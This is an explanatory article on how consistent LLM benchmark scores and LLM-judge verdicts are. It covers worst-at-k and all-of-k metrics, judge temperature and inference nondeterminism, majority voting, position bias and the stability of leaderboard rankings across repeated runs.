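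Judges can also differ in how strict they are. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) collected one answer from each of 20 models to each of the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, and had three judges grade the same answers. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores 0.077 above the overall average and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave scores 0.045 below it. That difference of 0.12 is about as large as the gap between the first and fifteenth models in the ranking, so HealthBench scores from different judges should not be compared directly.

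### The worst of k answers

HealthBench's worst-case score is called worst-at-k. An evaluator calculates it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each conversation and have the judge score each one.
2. Take every possible selection of $k$ answers to a conversation, keep the lowest score in each selection, and average these lowest scores.
3. Average the results over all conversations.

For one conversation with $N$ answers, whose scores from lowest to highest are $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_N$, the second step comes to

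$$\text{worst@}k = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{N-k+1} \binom{N-i}{k-1}\, s_i$$

The coefficient of each $s_i$ is the number of selections in which that answer has the lowest score. Suppose a model's four answers to one conversation score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3.

| k | Worst-at-k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 (the ordinary average) |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.30 (the lowest score) |

A worst-at-$k$ score can only fall or stay level as $k$ grows, so it means little unless $k$ is reported. When OpenAI sampled 16 answers per conversation, the worst could score a third lower than the average, according to the news site TechRound.

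Other medical evaluators have found larger drops. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applies worst-at-k to 60 cases with ten answers each. By $k = 10$, the score of MedGPT, a specialized medical model, had fallen by about a third, and those of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B by two thirds. Claude 3.7 scored below 0.1. Some of the difference between models may arise because the same loss in points is a larger share of a lower average. Two models whose answers vary equally could both lose 0.20, which is a third of an average of 0.60 but two thirds of an average of 0.30.

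Worst-at-k is more sensitive than the average to random error in the judge's scores. Suppose a model writes the same answer 16 times, and the judge's scores for it vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. These variations roughly cancel in the average, but the lowest score will typically be about 0.09 below it, so the model will look inconsistent even though its answers were identical. An evaluator can check for this by judging the lowest-scoring answers again. Scores that were low only because of judge error will mostly recover, while those of bad answers will stay low.

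The lowest-scoring answer also isn't always the most dangerous. In the invented conversation above, an answer that mentions all three good things and recommends the dangerous dose scores 12/20, or 0.60. A short, safe answer that mentions only the most important thing scores 0.50, so worst-at-k would use the safe answer's score and ignore the dangerous one. Someone worried about a specific harm would do better to count how often it appears in the model's answers.

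### Why the average barely moves

HealthBench averages over this many conversations are very stable from run to run, despite the drop of a third. When Flathers and colleagues repeated OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4.1 on the benchmark's 1,000 hardest conversations, they got 0.157, compared with OpenAI's published 0.16. Averages were similarly steady in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), where each model answered a full set of exam questions about a project management method five times under each of several prompts. The standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

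The same random variation can produce both the stable average and the large drop. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60 on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Suppose a model with this average drops by a third, to 0.40, when only the worst of 16 answers counts. If the scores of repeated answers follow a bell curve, the lowest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so a drop of 0.20 implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 for a single answer.

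In the average over 5,000 conversations, lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of that average between runs is only $0.11/\sqrt{5000}$, or about 0.002. These numbers are rough because real scores won't follow a bell curve exactly, but the drop to the worst answer is about a hundred times larger than that standard deviation. Adding conversations would make the average even steadier but wouldn't shrink the drop. A big drop in worst-at-k is therefore no reason to distrust the average.

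### Right every time

The arithmetic is simpler when answers are either right or wrong. A model that succeeds on a task with probability $p$ has a $p^k$ chance of succeeding on all of $k$ independent tries. At a 90% success rate, the chance of eight successes in eight tries is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

| Success rate on one try | All of 4 | All of 8 | All of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 97% | 89% | 78% | 61% |
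| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

The formula works only for a single task or for tasks that are all equally hard, so it can't generally be applied to a benchmark's average score. The two models described earlier both failed 5 prompts in 100, X because it always failed the same five and Y because it had a 5% chance of failing each prompt. If a prompt counts only when all eight tries succeed, X still scores 95%, but Y drops to 66%. The evaluator has to estimate the all-of-k rate for each prompt separately and then average the results. Raising the overall average to the power $k$ is correct for a model like Y but too pessimistic for every other model.

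Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on how the answers are used. A hospital whose doctors check and correct every draft reply mostly needs the average, because it indicates how much work the drafts will save. A developer comparing two versions of a model usually needs the average too, because it is steady enough to show small improvements. The operator of a service that sends unreviewed health advice to thousands of people needs to know how bad the worst answers are, because some people will get them. For someone who asks once, the worst of 16 underestimates the quality to expect, because most such people will get a better answer.

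Occasional failures also matter a lot in long chains of steps. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with a success rate of 96% to 98% can still fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% per step, a model will fail most tasks of 23 or more steps if errors are independent and it never notices and fixes one. Occasional failures matter little when a program can check each answer and reject the bad ones, as with code that has good tests. One success is then enough, and a model that is right 90% of the time will fail four tries in a row only once in 10,000 cases.

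Evaluators often repeat runs only to get a more stable average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how the firm calculates its main index of AI models from nine tests. The firm runs the two largest question sets, with 3,000 and 1,000 questions, once each, and five smaller ones, with 40 to 132 tasks, three to five times each. For at least three of those five, the index uses the success rate on a single try. The firm could use the same answers to calculate how often a model succeeds on every try.

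### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues made the all-of-k rate their main score and also required the model to handle close variants of each question. Their exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that one question in each family is the original, and the other three change its wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. More than half the questions come with an image. In one, the model sees a neon sign and has to list the color of the third letter of each word. The model tries each question four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

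The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score at 92.4%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The top five all reached 100% on a lenient version of the family score that requires only one success in four tries, so they could do these tasks, but not on every try.

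Astra's errors cluster in a small share of families. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 out of 16 in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. A family's 16 answers contain 0.35 errors on average (16 × 2.2%), but only 7.6% of families have any errors, so those that do must average between four and five. Astra is more like model X than model Y, because it has specific weaknesses and is otherwise very dependable.

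Repeating a question in one fixed wording can miss such weaknesses completely. If a model always answers the original question correctly but always fails one of its three variants, its family score is zero, yet an evaluator who has only the original will measure a success rate of 100%, however many times the model answers it. Only new versions can show whether the model has the skill or just happens to manage one version, because re-sampling shows only how much the answers to that version vary. Since the family score requires success on both repeated tries and variants, it doesn't alone reveal how much of a model's loss comes from each.

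The exam is also not a representative sample of everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models would surely do better on easy questions not selected this way. The selection also favors questions that models sometimes get wrong, which is where single-try and all-of-k scores differ most.

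According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but their average accuracy on one attempt was 90.8%. That is lower than the best models' single-try scores on the whole exam, and people would presumably fail some families too if they had to get 16 out of 16. The low family scores are therefore good evidence that models are inconsistent, but only weak evidence that they are less consistent than people.

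Requiring 16 correct answers also makes the score less precise. Rojas reports that Kelly and colleagues calculate their error bars by resampling whole families, and there are only 136 families. For a score of 80.5%, the margin of error could be almost 7 points either way, so small differences between models on this score are unreliable.

### How much the wording itself matters

The variants in Humanity's First Exam can change the objects or layout of a question as well as its phrasing. Earlier researchers had found that even harmless changes in phrasing or format could change benchmark scores a great deal. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the scoring often caused these shifts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in instruction wording and in details such as whether answer options were labelled with letters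 or numbers. All models answered at temperature 0, so random word choice had little effect on the results.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template. These scores used a traditional method that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Hua and colleagues then had the model write its answer and used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether it meant the same as the correct one. The standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

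The ranking of models also became more stable, though not equally on every benchmark. Hua and colleagues calculated the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ranking still depended a lot on the template. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the three commercial models were included, but probably because they were easy to tell apart from the small open ones.

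A program without an LLM can also fix rigid scoring. On a benchmark of math problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes different ways of writing the same expression, and the rankings were as stable as with the LLM judge (0.96 for both). Judging was also easier in this study than in HealthBench, because the judge was given the correct answer. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed no model's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge by more than 0.8 points.

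These results mean that evaluators should worry less about the effect of prompt wording on averages, provided the scoring accepts different ways of expressing the same answer. Wording can still affect individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions were either answered correctly under every template or answered incorrectly under every template, and on GPQA Diamond only 52% were. These figures include questions the model always got wrong, so the share it always got right must be lower.

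Hua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of stability, which it is for averages. But a model that gets a question right under 11 wordings and wrong under the twelfth fails that question by the standard of Humanity's First Exam. Of the 50 ARC-Challenge questions that people checked, Gemma 2 got 7 right under some wordings and wrong under others, even though its average hardly changed.

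## Grading the same answers again: a government safety tool and a fifty-repeat test

Grading the same answers again shows how much a score varies because the judge is inconsistent. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) did this with aisev, an open-source tool that Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) released in September 2025 to help companies test their AI systems.

### Borderline verdicts in aisev

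Japan AISI's task force on the safety tool aisev describes it in *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (2026). The tool sends 258 questions to a chatbot or other text-based system, and a judge model checks each answer against a written description of what a good answer should do. People fill in another 92 checklist items on things the judge model can't assess, such as who is accountable for the system. The tool then scores the system on ten aspects of safety, including harmful output, fairness and privacy.

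Tamba found that the tool's code calls the judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applies its default of 1.0, as it did for Larsen's Claude judge. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline items switched between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50% on a single item. That is close to the maximum possible for 20 runs, whether disagreement means the share of runs that gave the less common verdict (at most 50%) or the share of pairs of runs that differed (at most 53%).

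Setting the temperature to zero helped, but 1 or 2 of Tamba's 7 borderline items still changed, even when Tamba also restricted the judge to the single most likely word at every step, which removes chance from the choice of words. The whole experiment took 690 calls to models from two providers.

The seven items are a very small set of borderline cases, where verdicts are most likely to change, so we can't use them to estimate what share of aisev's 258 verdicts would change. That share must also depend on the system being tested, since a system that gives clearer answers will have fewer borderline ones. If seven of the 258 verdicts were coin flips and all questions counted equally, the overall pass rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points.

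The scores for individual aspects of safety are less stable. If one aspect has 25 questions and three of the verdicts are equally likely to go either way, a developer who runs the test twice without changing anything will see the score change by at least 4 points about two times in three, and by 8 points or more about one time in five. Japan AISI sets no pass mark and intends the tool mainly for comparing a system before and after a change, so a developer could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a new safety filter.

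Before Tamba's paper came out, the task force warned in its April 2026 report that testing each item once can give a wrong result and that verdicts can vary with the judge. It suggested repeated runs and several judges, but listed these as topics to consider and said explicitly that they were not a development plan. Japan AISI had scheduled a second version of the tool for the first half of 2026, to incorporate the results of an industry working group. It does not appear to have announced any change to the judge's settings since Tamba's paper.

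### What temperature does to a close verdict

A language model gives every possible next word a numerical score, and the temperature determines how strongly the model favors the words with higher scores. If a judge's verdict is a single word, either "pass" or "fail", the chance of a pass is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{pass}} - z_{\text{fail}})/T}}$$

Here $z_{\text{pass}}$ and $z_{\text{fail}}$ are the scores of the two words, and $T$ is the temperature. If "pass" leads by 5, the judge passes the answer 99.3% of the time at temperature 1.0, so lowering the temperature makes almost no difference. If "pass" leads by only 0.2, it passes the answer 55% of the time at temperature 1.0, 88% at 0.1, and, in theory, always at zero.

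Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, which gives random variation more chances to affect the result. A different word early on can change the rest of the explanation, and the judge may then reach a different verdict.

Earlier studies summarized by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at 1.0. Numerical scores also vary more at higher temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0.

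The judge still ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88 between its average scores and the intended levels. This was a fairly easy test, because the answers came from three widely separated levels and averaging five scores removes much of the noise. But it shows that averaging noisy individual scores can produce a stable ranking.

Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, so an evaluator who uses either model as a judge has to handle the variation another way, such as by having it grade each answer several times.

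### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

Rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions for each word.

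When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, every result was identical to the last digit. People often blame the order on the chip's many processors, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable sequence, but the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models.

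The main cause is variation in the batch size, the number of requests the server handles at once. When the batch is large, each processor can compute whole sums in a fixed order. When it is small, some processors would be idle, so the software may split a long sum among several processors and then add the partial results. That changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The server would return the same answers to exactly the same set of requests, but each user controls only their own request and can't know how busy the server is.

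Many large models have another possible source of variation. In a "mixture of experts" model, a router sends each word to a few of the model's many sub-networks. If two sub-networks are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, which changes the calculation by much more than a rounding error. In some systems, each sub-network can also process only a limited number of words per batch, so other people's requests can take up the places.

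Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

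A judge's verdict is far less sensitive to rounding than its full text is, because many different explanations lead to the same verdict. The verdict flips only if rounding changes it directly or changes something in the explanation that it depends on, so flips at temperature zero occur mainly on borderline items.

### Exact repeatability and its cost

Thinking Machines solved the problem by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This required new versions of three operations in the model, and it made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical. It also made the model slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, then fell to 42 after some improvements.

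Other developers soon built the method into widely used software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running language models, and recommends the feature mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The feature did not yet work with mixture-of-experts models. Users can also give each request a random seed, which makes answers repeatable even above temperature zero. An evaluator could use ten seeds to collect ten varied verdicts from a judge, and someone else with the same set-up could reproduce all ten.

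An evaluator who pays a company for access to a judge can't install any of this, since only the company can change how its servers do the calculations. Exact repeatability also holds only for one combination of hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of chips could noticeably change a model's answers at temperature 0, especially for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over their long chains of thought.

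A more basic objection to relying on repeatability is that freezing a judge's settings produces what Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call "fixed randomness". If a judge would fail an answer 45% of the time at its normal settings, fixing the seed gives everyone the same verdict, but which verdict they get is still largely luck. Rerunning the judge also no longer produces the conflicting verdicts that would have warned the evaluator.

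*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of judges that choose the safer of two answers, also found that votes changed between runs at temperature 0. It treats these changes as informative because tiny calculation errors can change a vote only if the judge rated the two answers almost equally safe. The paper therefore suggests repeating and averaging these judges' votes. If two answers really are equally safe, an even split describes them better than a steady vote for one.

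### Fifty verdicts on each pair

Yagubyan measured how judges' verdicts split when a comparison is repeated. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature of 1.0. In every pair, one answer came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from the larger GPT-4o. Yagubyan chose pairs in which the two answers were similar in quality, and when the judges scored the answers separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

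| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minority share | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median minority share | 4% | 6% |
| Pairs with 50 identical verdicts | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Pairs with a minority share above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Highest minority share | 46% | 56% |
| Mean minority share at temperature 0 (10 verdicts) | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The mean over both judges is 13.6%, but few pairs are near it. Each judge was completely consistent on about a third of the pairs and fairly consistent on many others, but its verdicts on a few pairs were close to evenly split. The highest minority share exceeds 50% because the judge could also declare a tie. On that pair, the most common of the three verdicts came up only 22 times out of 50.

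Yagubyan describes 14 of the pairs as easy, with an average minority share of 2.9%, and 15 as hard, with an average of 23.6%. Yagubyan defined "hard" as having a minority share of at least 10%, so this difference doesn't show that difficulty causes unstable verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) provides better evidence. It tested judges on an easy and a hard set of comparisons. For a small Qwen3 model, the paper's measure of unstable preferences was about 0.13 on the easy set and 0.38 on the hard one. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed either figure.

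Which pairs are close also seems to depend on the judge. On coding questions, the minority share averaged 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini, while on reasoning questions it was 11% and 32%. On ethics, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, but GPT-4.1-mini had a minority share of 27%. Each of these categories had only two or three pairs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

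The judges' separate scores for each answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points when a judge scored the same answer repeatedly. If one answer gets a single 8 and another a single 9, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is better. Yagubyan calculates that this noise accounts for 45% of the variance in the scores, but the share is that high partly because the answers were so similar in quality. If their quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have accounted for only 8%.

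### How many votes a verdict needs

The obvious way to deal with an inconsistent judge is to ask several times and take the majority. If the judge gives its usual verdict with probability $p$ each time and only two verdicts are possible, the chance that at least two of three votes are for the usual verdict is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.86$, as in Yagubyan's average, this comes to about 95%. So three votes would seem to be enough.

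Yagubyan repeatedly drew a few of the 50 verdicts at random and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, the majority of three matched about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% required 11 verdicts.

The calculation is wrong because it assumes the judge has the same 86% chance of giving its usual verdict on every pair. If a judge instead never changes its verdict on half the pairs and gives its usual verdict 72% of the time on the other half, the average is still 86%. Extra votes don't change the result for the first half, and three votes raise the second half only to 81%, so the overall figure is 90%, as in Yagubyan's data. Reaching 95% takes about seven votes. Yagubyan's verdicts were more uneven than this, with some pairs close to an even split, so they needed more votes.

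The number of votes rises steeply as the split gets closer to even.

| Chance of the usual verdict on each vote | Votes needed for a 95% chance that the majority matches it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

For pairs near the bottom of this table, even Yagubyan's 50 verdicts are too few for a dependable reference, because another 50 might have a different majority. There is also little reason to pay for 270 votes to learn that a judge slightly prefers one answer. After about ten votes, an evaluator can record the pair as too close to call and spend the rest of the money elsewhere. With any number of votes, the majority is only the judge's usual opinion, which may be wrong.

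Majority voting can also distort an aggregate score. If a judge prefers model X's answer 60% of the time on every prompt, averaging all the votes gives X a win rate of 60%. But with enough votes per prompt, X wins the majority on every prompt, and its win rate becomes 100%. The majority can be used to decide individual prompts, but the share of votes is usually better for computing an average.

Yagubyan recommends collecting at least ten verdicts per pair at temperature 0, but the evidence for this number comes from verdicts at temperature 1.0. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini mostly gives the same verdict each time, so ten verdicts contain much less information than ten at temperature 1.0. They can reveal pairs that are almost exactly tied, but they won't reveal that a judge would choose the other answer 40% of the time at its normal settings.

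### Whether shuffling the answers inflated the flips

Some of the instability that Yagubyan measured may be position bias. According to the paper, the order of the two answers was random in each repeat. If so, a judge that always picks the first answer would appear to change its verdict about half the time.

Shuffling inflates the minority share, and so adds apparent noise, only on pairs where the order changes the judge's usual verdict. Suppose a judge prefers answer X 90% of the time when X comes first and 60% when it comes second. The minority share is 10% in one order and 40% in the other, and with shuffling it is the average, 25%. Now suppose the judge prefers X 80% of the time when X comes first and 30% when it comes second. The minority shares are 20% and 30%, which also average 25%, but with shuffling X wins 55% of the time, so the minority share is 45%.

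The results at temperature 0 give a rough idea of how many such pairs there were, assuming that Yagubyan shuffled the answers there too. A pair whose verdict depends entirely on the order would still flip at temperature 0, with an average minority share of about 38% over ten repeats. GPT-4o-mini's overall mean of 2.8% therefore allows at most about two such pairs out of 29, which could explain at most a quarter of its instability at temperature 1.0. GPT-4.1-mini's mean of 7.9% allows at most about six, which could explain as much as three quarters.

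Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips at temperature 0 to rounding and batching. But GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 7 pairs, and on those pairs its less common verdict came up 33% of the time on average, which is close to what shuffling alone would produce. This isn't proof that shuffling caused the flips, because near-ties that rounding tips back and forth could produce a similar split.

The paper's confusing labels make its results hard to interpret further. Yagubyan uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, which can't be the same if the order was random. This also makes the paper's finding on position bias ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini preferred "A" in 21 of 29 pairs, which could mean that it favors the first answer or its own, and Yagubyan acknowledges the second possibility. Repeating the verdicts separately in each order would have distinguished noise from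 position bias.

### Reliability coefficients from earlier studies

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty did keep the order fixed. They took 55 questions from three benchmarks, generated five answers to each, and had judges pick the best answer 100 times, changing only the random seed. In a preliminary test with three judges at temperature 0.25, they calculated how well the judges agreed with each other on each of the 100 repeats. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, so a researcher who ran the comparison once could have reported weak agreement or perfect agreement. Extreme values were rare, however, and half of the results were between 0.40 and 0.47.

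Their main measure is McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient from psychology. If the errors in different repeats are independent, it is

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum \theta_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the $i$-th repeat reflects the judge's underlying opinion, and $\theta_i$ is the variance of its error. Omega measures the reliability of all the repeats together. If every repeat is equally informative, the Spearman–Brown formula gives omega when each repeat is treated as one item, so omega can exceed 0.9 over 100 repeats even when single verdicts are very unreliable. A high omega over 100 repeats shows that 100 verdicts are enough, but an evaluator who collects only one needs to know the reliability of a single verdict.

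In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used Krippendorff's alpha, which does apply to single verdicts. It is similar to Cohen's kappa but works with any number of raters, and here three runs of the same judge served as the raters. By convention, researchers look for an alpha of at least 0.8.

| Judge | Is a summary consistent with its source? (SummaC) | Which of two conversations is better? (MT-Bench) |
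|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Requiring three matching verdicts is a stricter test than the one behind Yagubyan's much higher figure of 86%. A judge that chose between two verdicts and gave its usual one 85% of the time on every item would also give three matching verdicts on about 61% of items.

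Haldar and Hockenmaier then compared the verdicts on summaries with human labels, which shows whether repeating the verdicts makes them more accurate as well as steadier. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | One run without random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
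| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off the randomness made each judge slightly less accurate than an average random run, though the differences could be chance. The majority of three runs was more accurate than either, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. The choice of judge mattered much more, since a single run of Qwen3 was 18 points more accurate than the majority of three runs of Llama.

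## Ten re-runs of a leaderboard: unstable verdicts, mostly stable rankings

Most people who use a benchmark see only a ranking of models, in which each model's place depends on hundreds of verdicts. To find out how much an inconsistent judge affects such a ranking, Ayyagari stored one set of answers from ten models and had each of four judges assess them ten times.

The ten models came from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, and each wrote its answers once, at temperature 0. The main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four judges ran at temperature 0, and their model versions stayed the same throughout. They compared each answer with a baseline answer on Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons per run) and on AlpacaEval 2, the version of AlpacaEval with a GPT-4 Turbo baseline (8,050 per run). On MT-Bench they scored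 each answer separately. The experiment produced about half a million verdicts and cost roughly 5,000 dollars.

Because the answers never changed, any difference between two runs must come from the judging, presumably from rounding and batching.

### How many verdicts changed

When the Gemini judge assessed the same comparison twice, its two verdicts differed 4.9% of the time on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval. Over all ten runs, its verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons and 13.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Where the verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

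That 40% is less alarming than it sounds, because it covers only comparisons in which at least one of the ten verdicts differed from the others. One differing verdict means that 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 20%, and an even split gives 56%, so the figure had to fall between the two. The way the verdicts split is more informative. Only 26% of the unstable Arena-Hard comparisons had a single differing verdict, while half were split 7 to 3 or more evenly, so about 6% of all the comparisons were close calls for this judge.

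The judges differed enormously in how often they changed their verdicts.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The first two columns show how often two runs gave different verdicts. The MT-Bench column shows how often two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher on a question, or whether they tied. Sonnet 4.6 was more stable than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard but less stable on MT-Bench, so the more stable judge on one benchmark can be the less stable one on another.

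When a judge's verdict on a comparison changed between runs, the disagreement rate was 34% to 40% for every judge. The judges therefore differed in how many comparisons they gave inconsistent verdicts on, but hardly at all in how evenly those verdicts split.

Haiku's disagreement rate can change a lot with the set-up. Two runs disagreed 0.13% of the time in the main study but 2.9% of the time in a pilot, where Ayyagari had Haiku compare two Gemini models' answers to 80 Arena-Hard prompts. The Gemini judge's rate in the pilot was 6% to 8%, only a little above its later figure. The pilot compared two related models with each other instead of with an old GPT-4 baseline, which may have produced more close calls, and it let the judges write their verdicts as free text instead of filling in a fixed form. It isn't clear why these changes would have affected Haiku so much more than Gemini. The gap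 between judges evidently also depends heavily on the set-up, so the main study's forty-fold gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 may not hold elsewhere.

### Why the average stays steady

On Arena-Hard, 12.5% of a typical model's 500 verdicts is about 62. Suppose all 62 were coin flips, which is worse than what Ayyagari found, and the other 438 stayed the same. The model would win about 31 of the 62, give or take 4, so its win rate would typically move by about 0.8 percentage points from run to run.

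The disagreement rate gives a more exact limit. If a judge picks the tested model's answer with probability $p$, the variance of one verdict is $p(1-p)$, and the chance that two runs disagree is $2p(1-p)$. The variance is therefore half the disagreement rate. Averaging over $n$ prompts with a mean disagreement rate of $f$ gives

$$\text{standard deviation of the win rate between runs} \le \sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}$$

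The formula gives an upper limit because some verdicts change only from a win to a tie, which moves the score half as far as a change to a loss. For the Gemini judge the limit is 0.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.6 points on AlpacaEval. With only 20 prompts, the same judge could move the score by 3.5 points.

One close pair of models in Ayyagari's data fits this calculation well. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B had 39.3%. The difference between two such scores should vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a gap of 0.3 points should reverse in a little over a third of runs. Under the Gemini judge, the expected order held in 6 of the 10 runs.

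Chance changes in the verdicts cancel out across prompts because each verdict comes from a separate request, and a chance change in one is independent of a change in another. Consistent errors, such as a preference for long answers, don't cancel.

### What moved in the ranking

Every judge put the same model first in all ten of its runs on Arena-Hard. No model's win rate crossed 50% between runs, so the verdict on whether a model beat the baseline never changed. The Gemini judge also kept the same models in its top three and top five every time, but other judges did not.

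| Judge on Arena-Hard | Average Kendall's tau between two runs | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs of runs with a different top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.98 | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.92 | 0% | 53% |

The ranges arise because some models tied exactly, and the result depends on how Ayyagari breaks the tie.

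The models in the top five can differ in half of all pairs of runs even when the ranking is mostly stable. If two closely matched models compete for fifth place, and one takes it in six of the ten runs and the other in the remaining four, the top five differs in 24 of the 45 pairs, or 53%.

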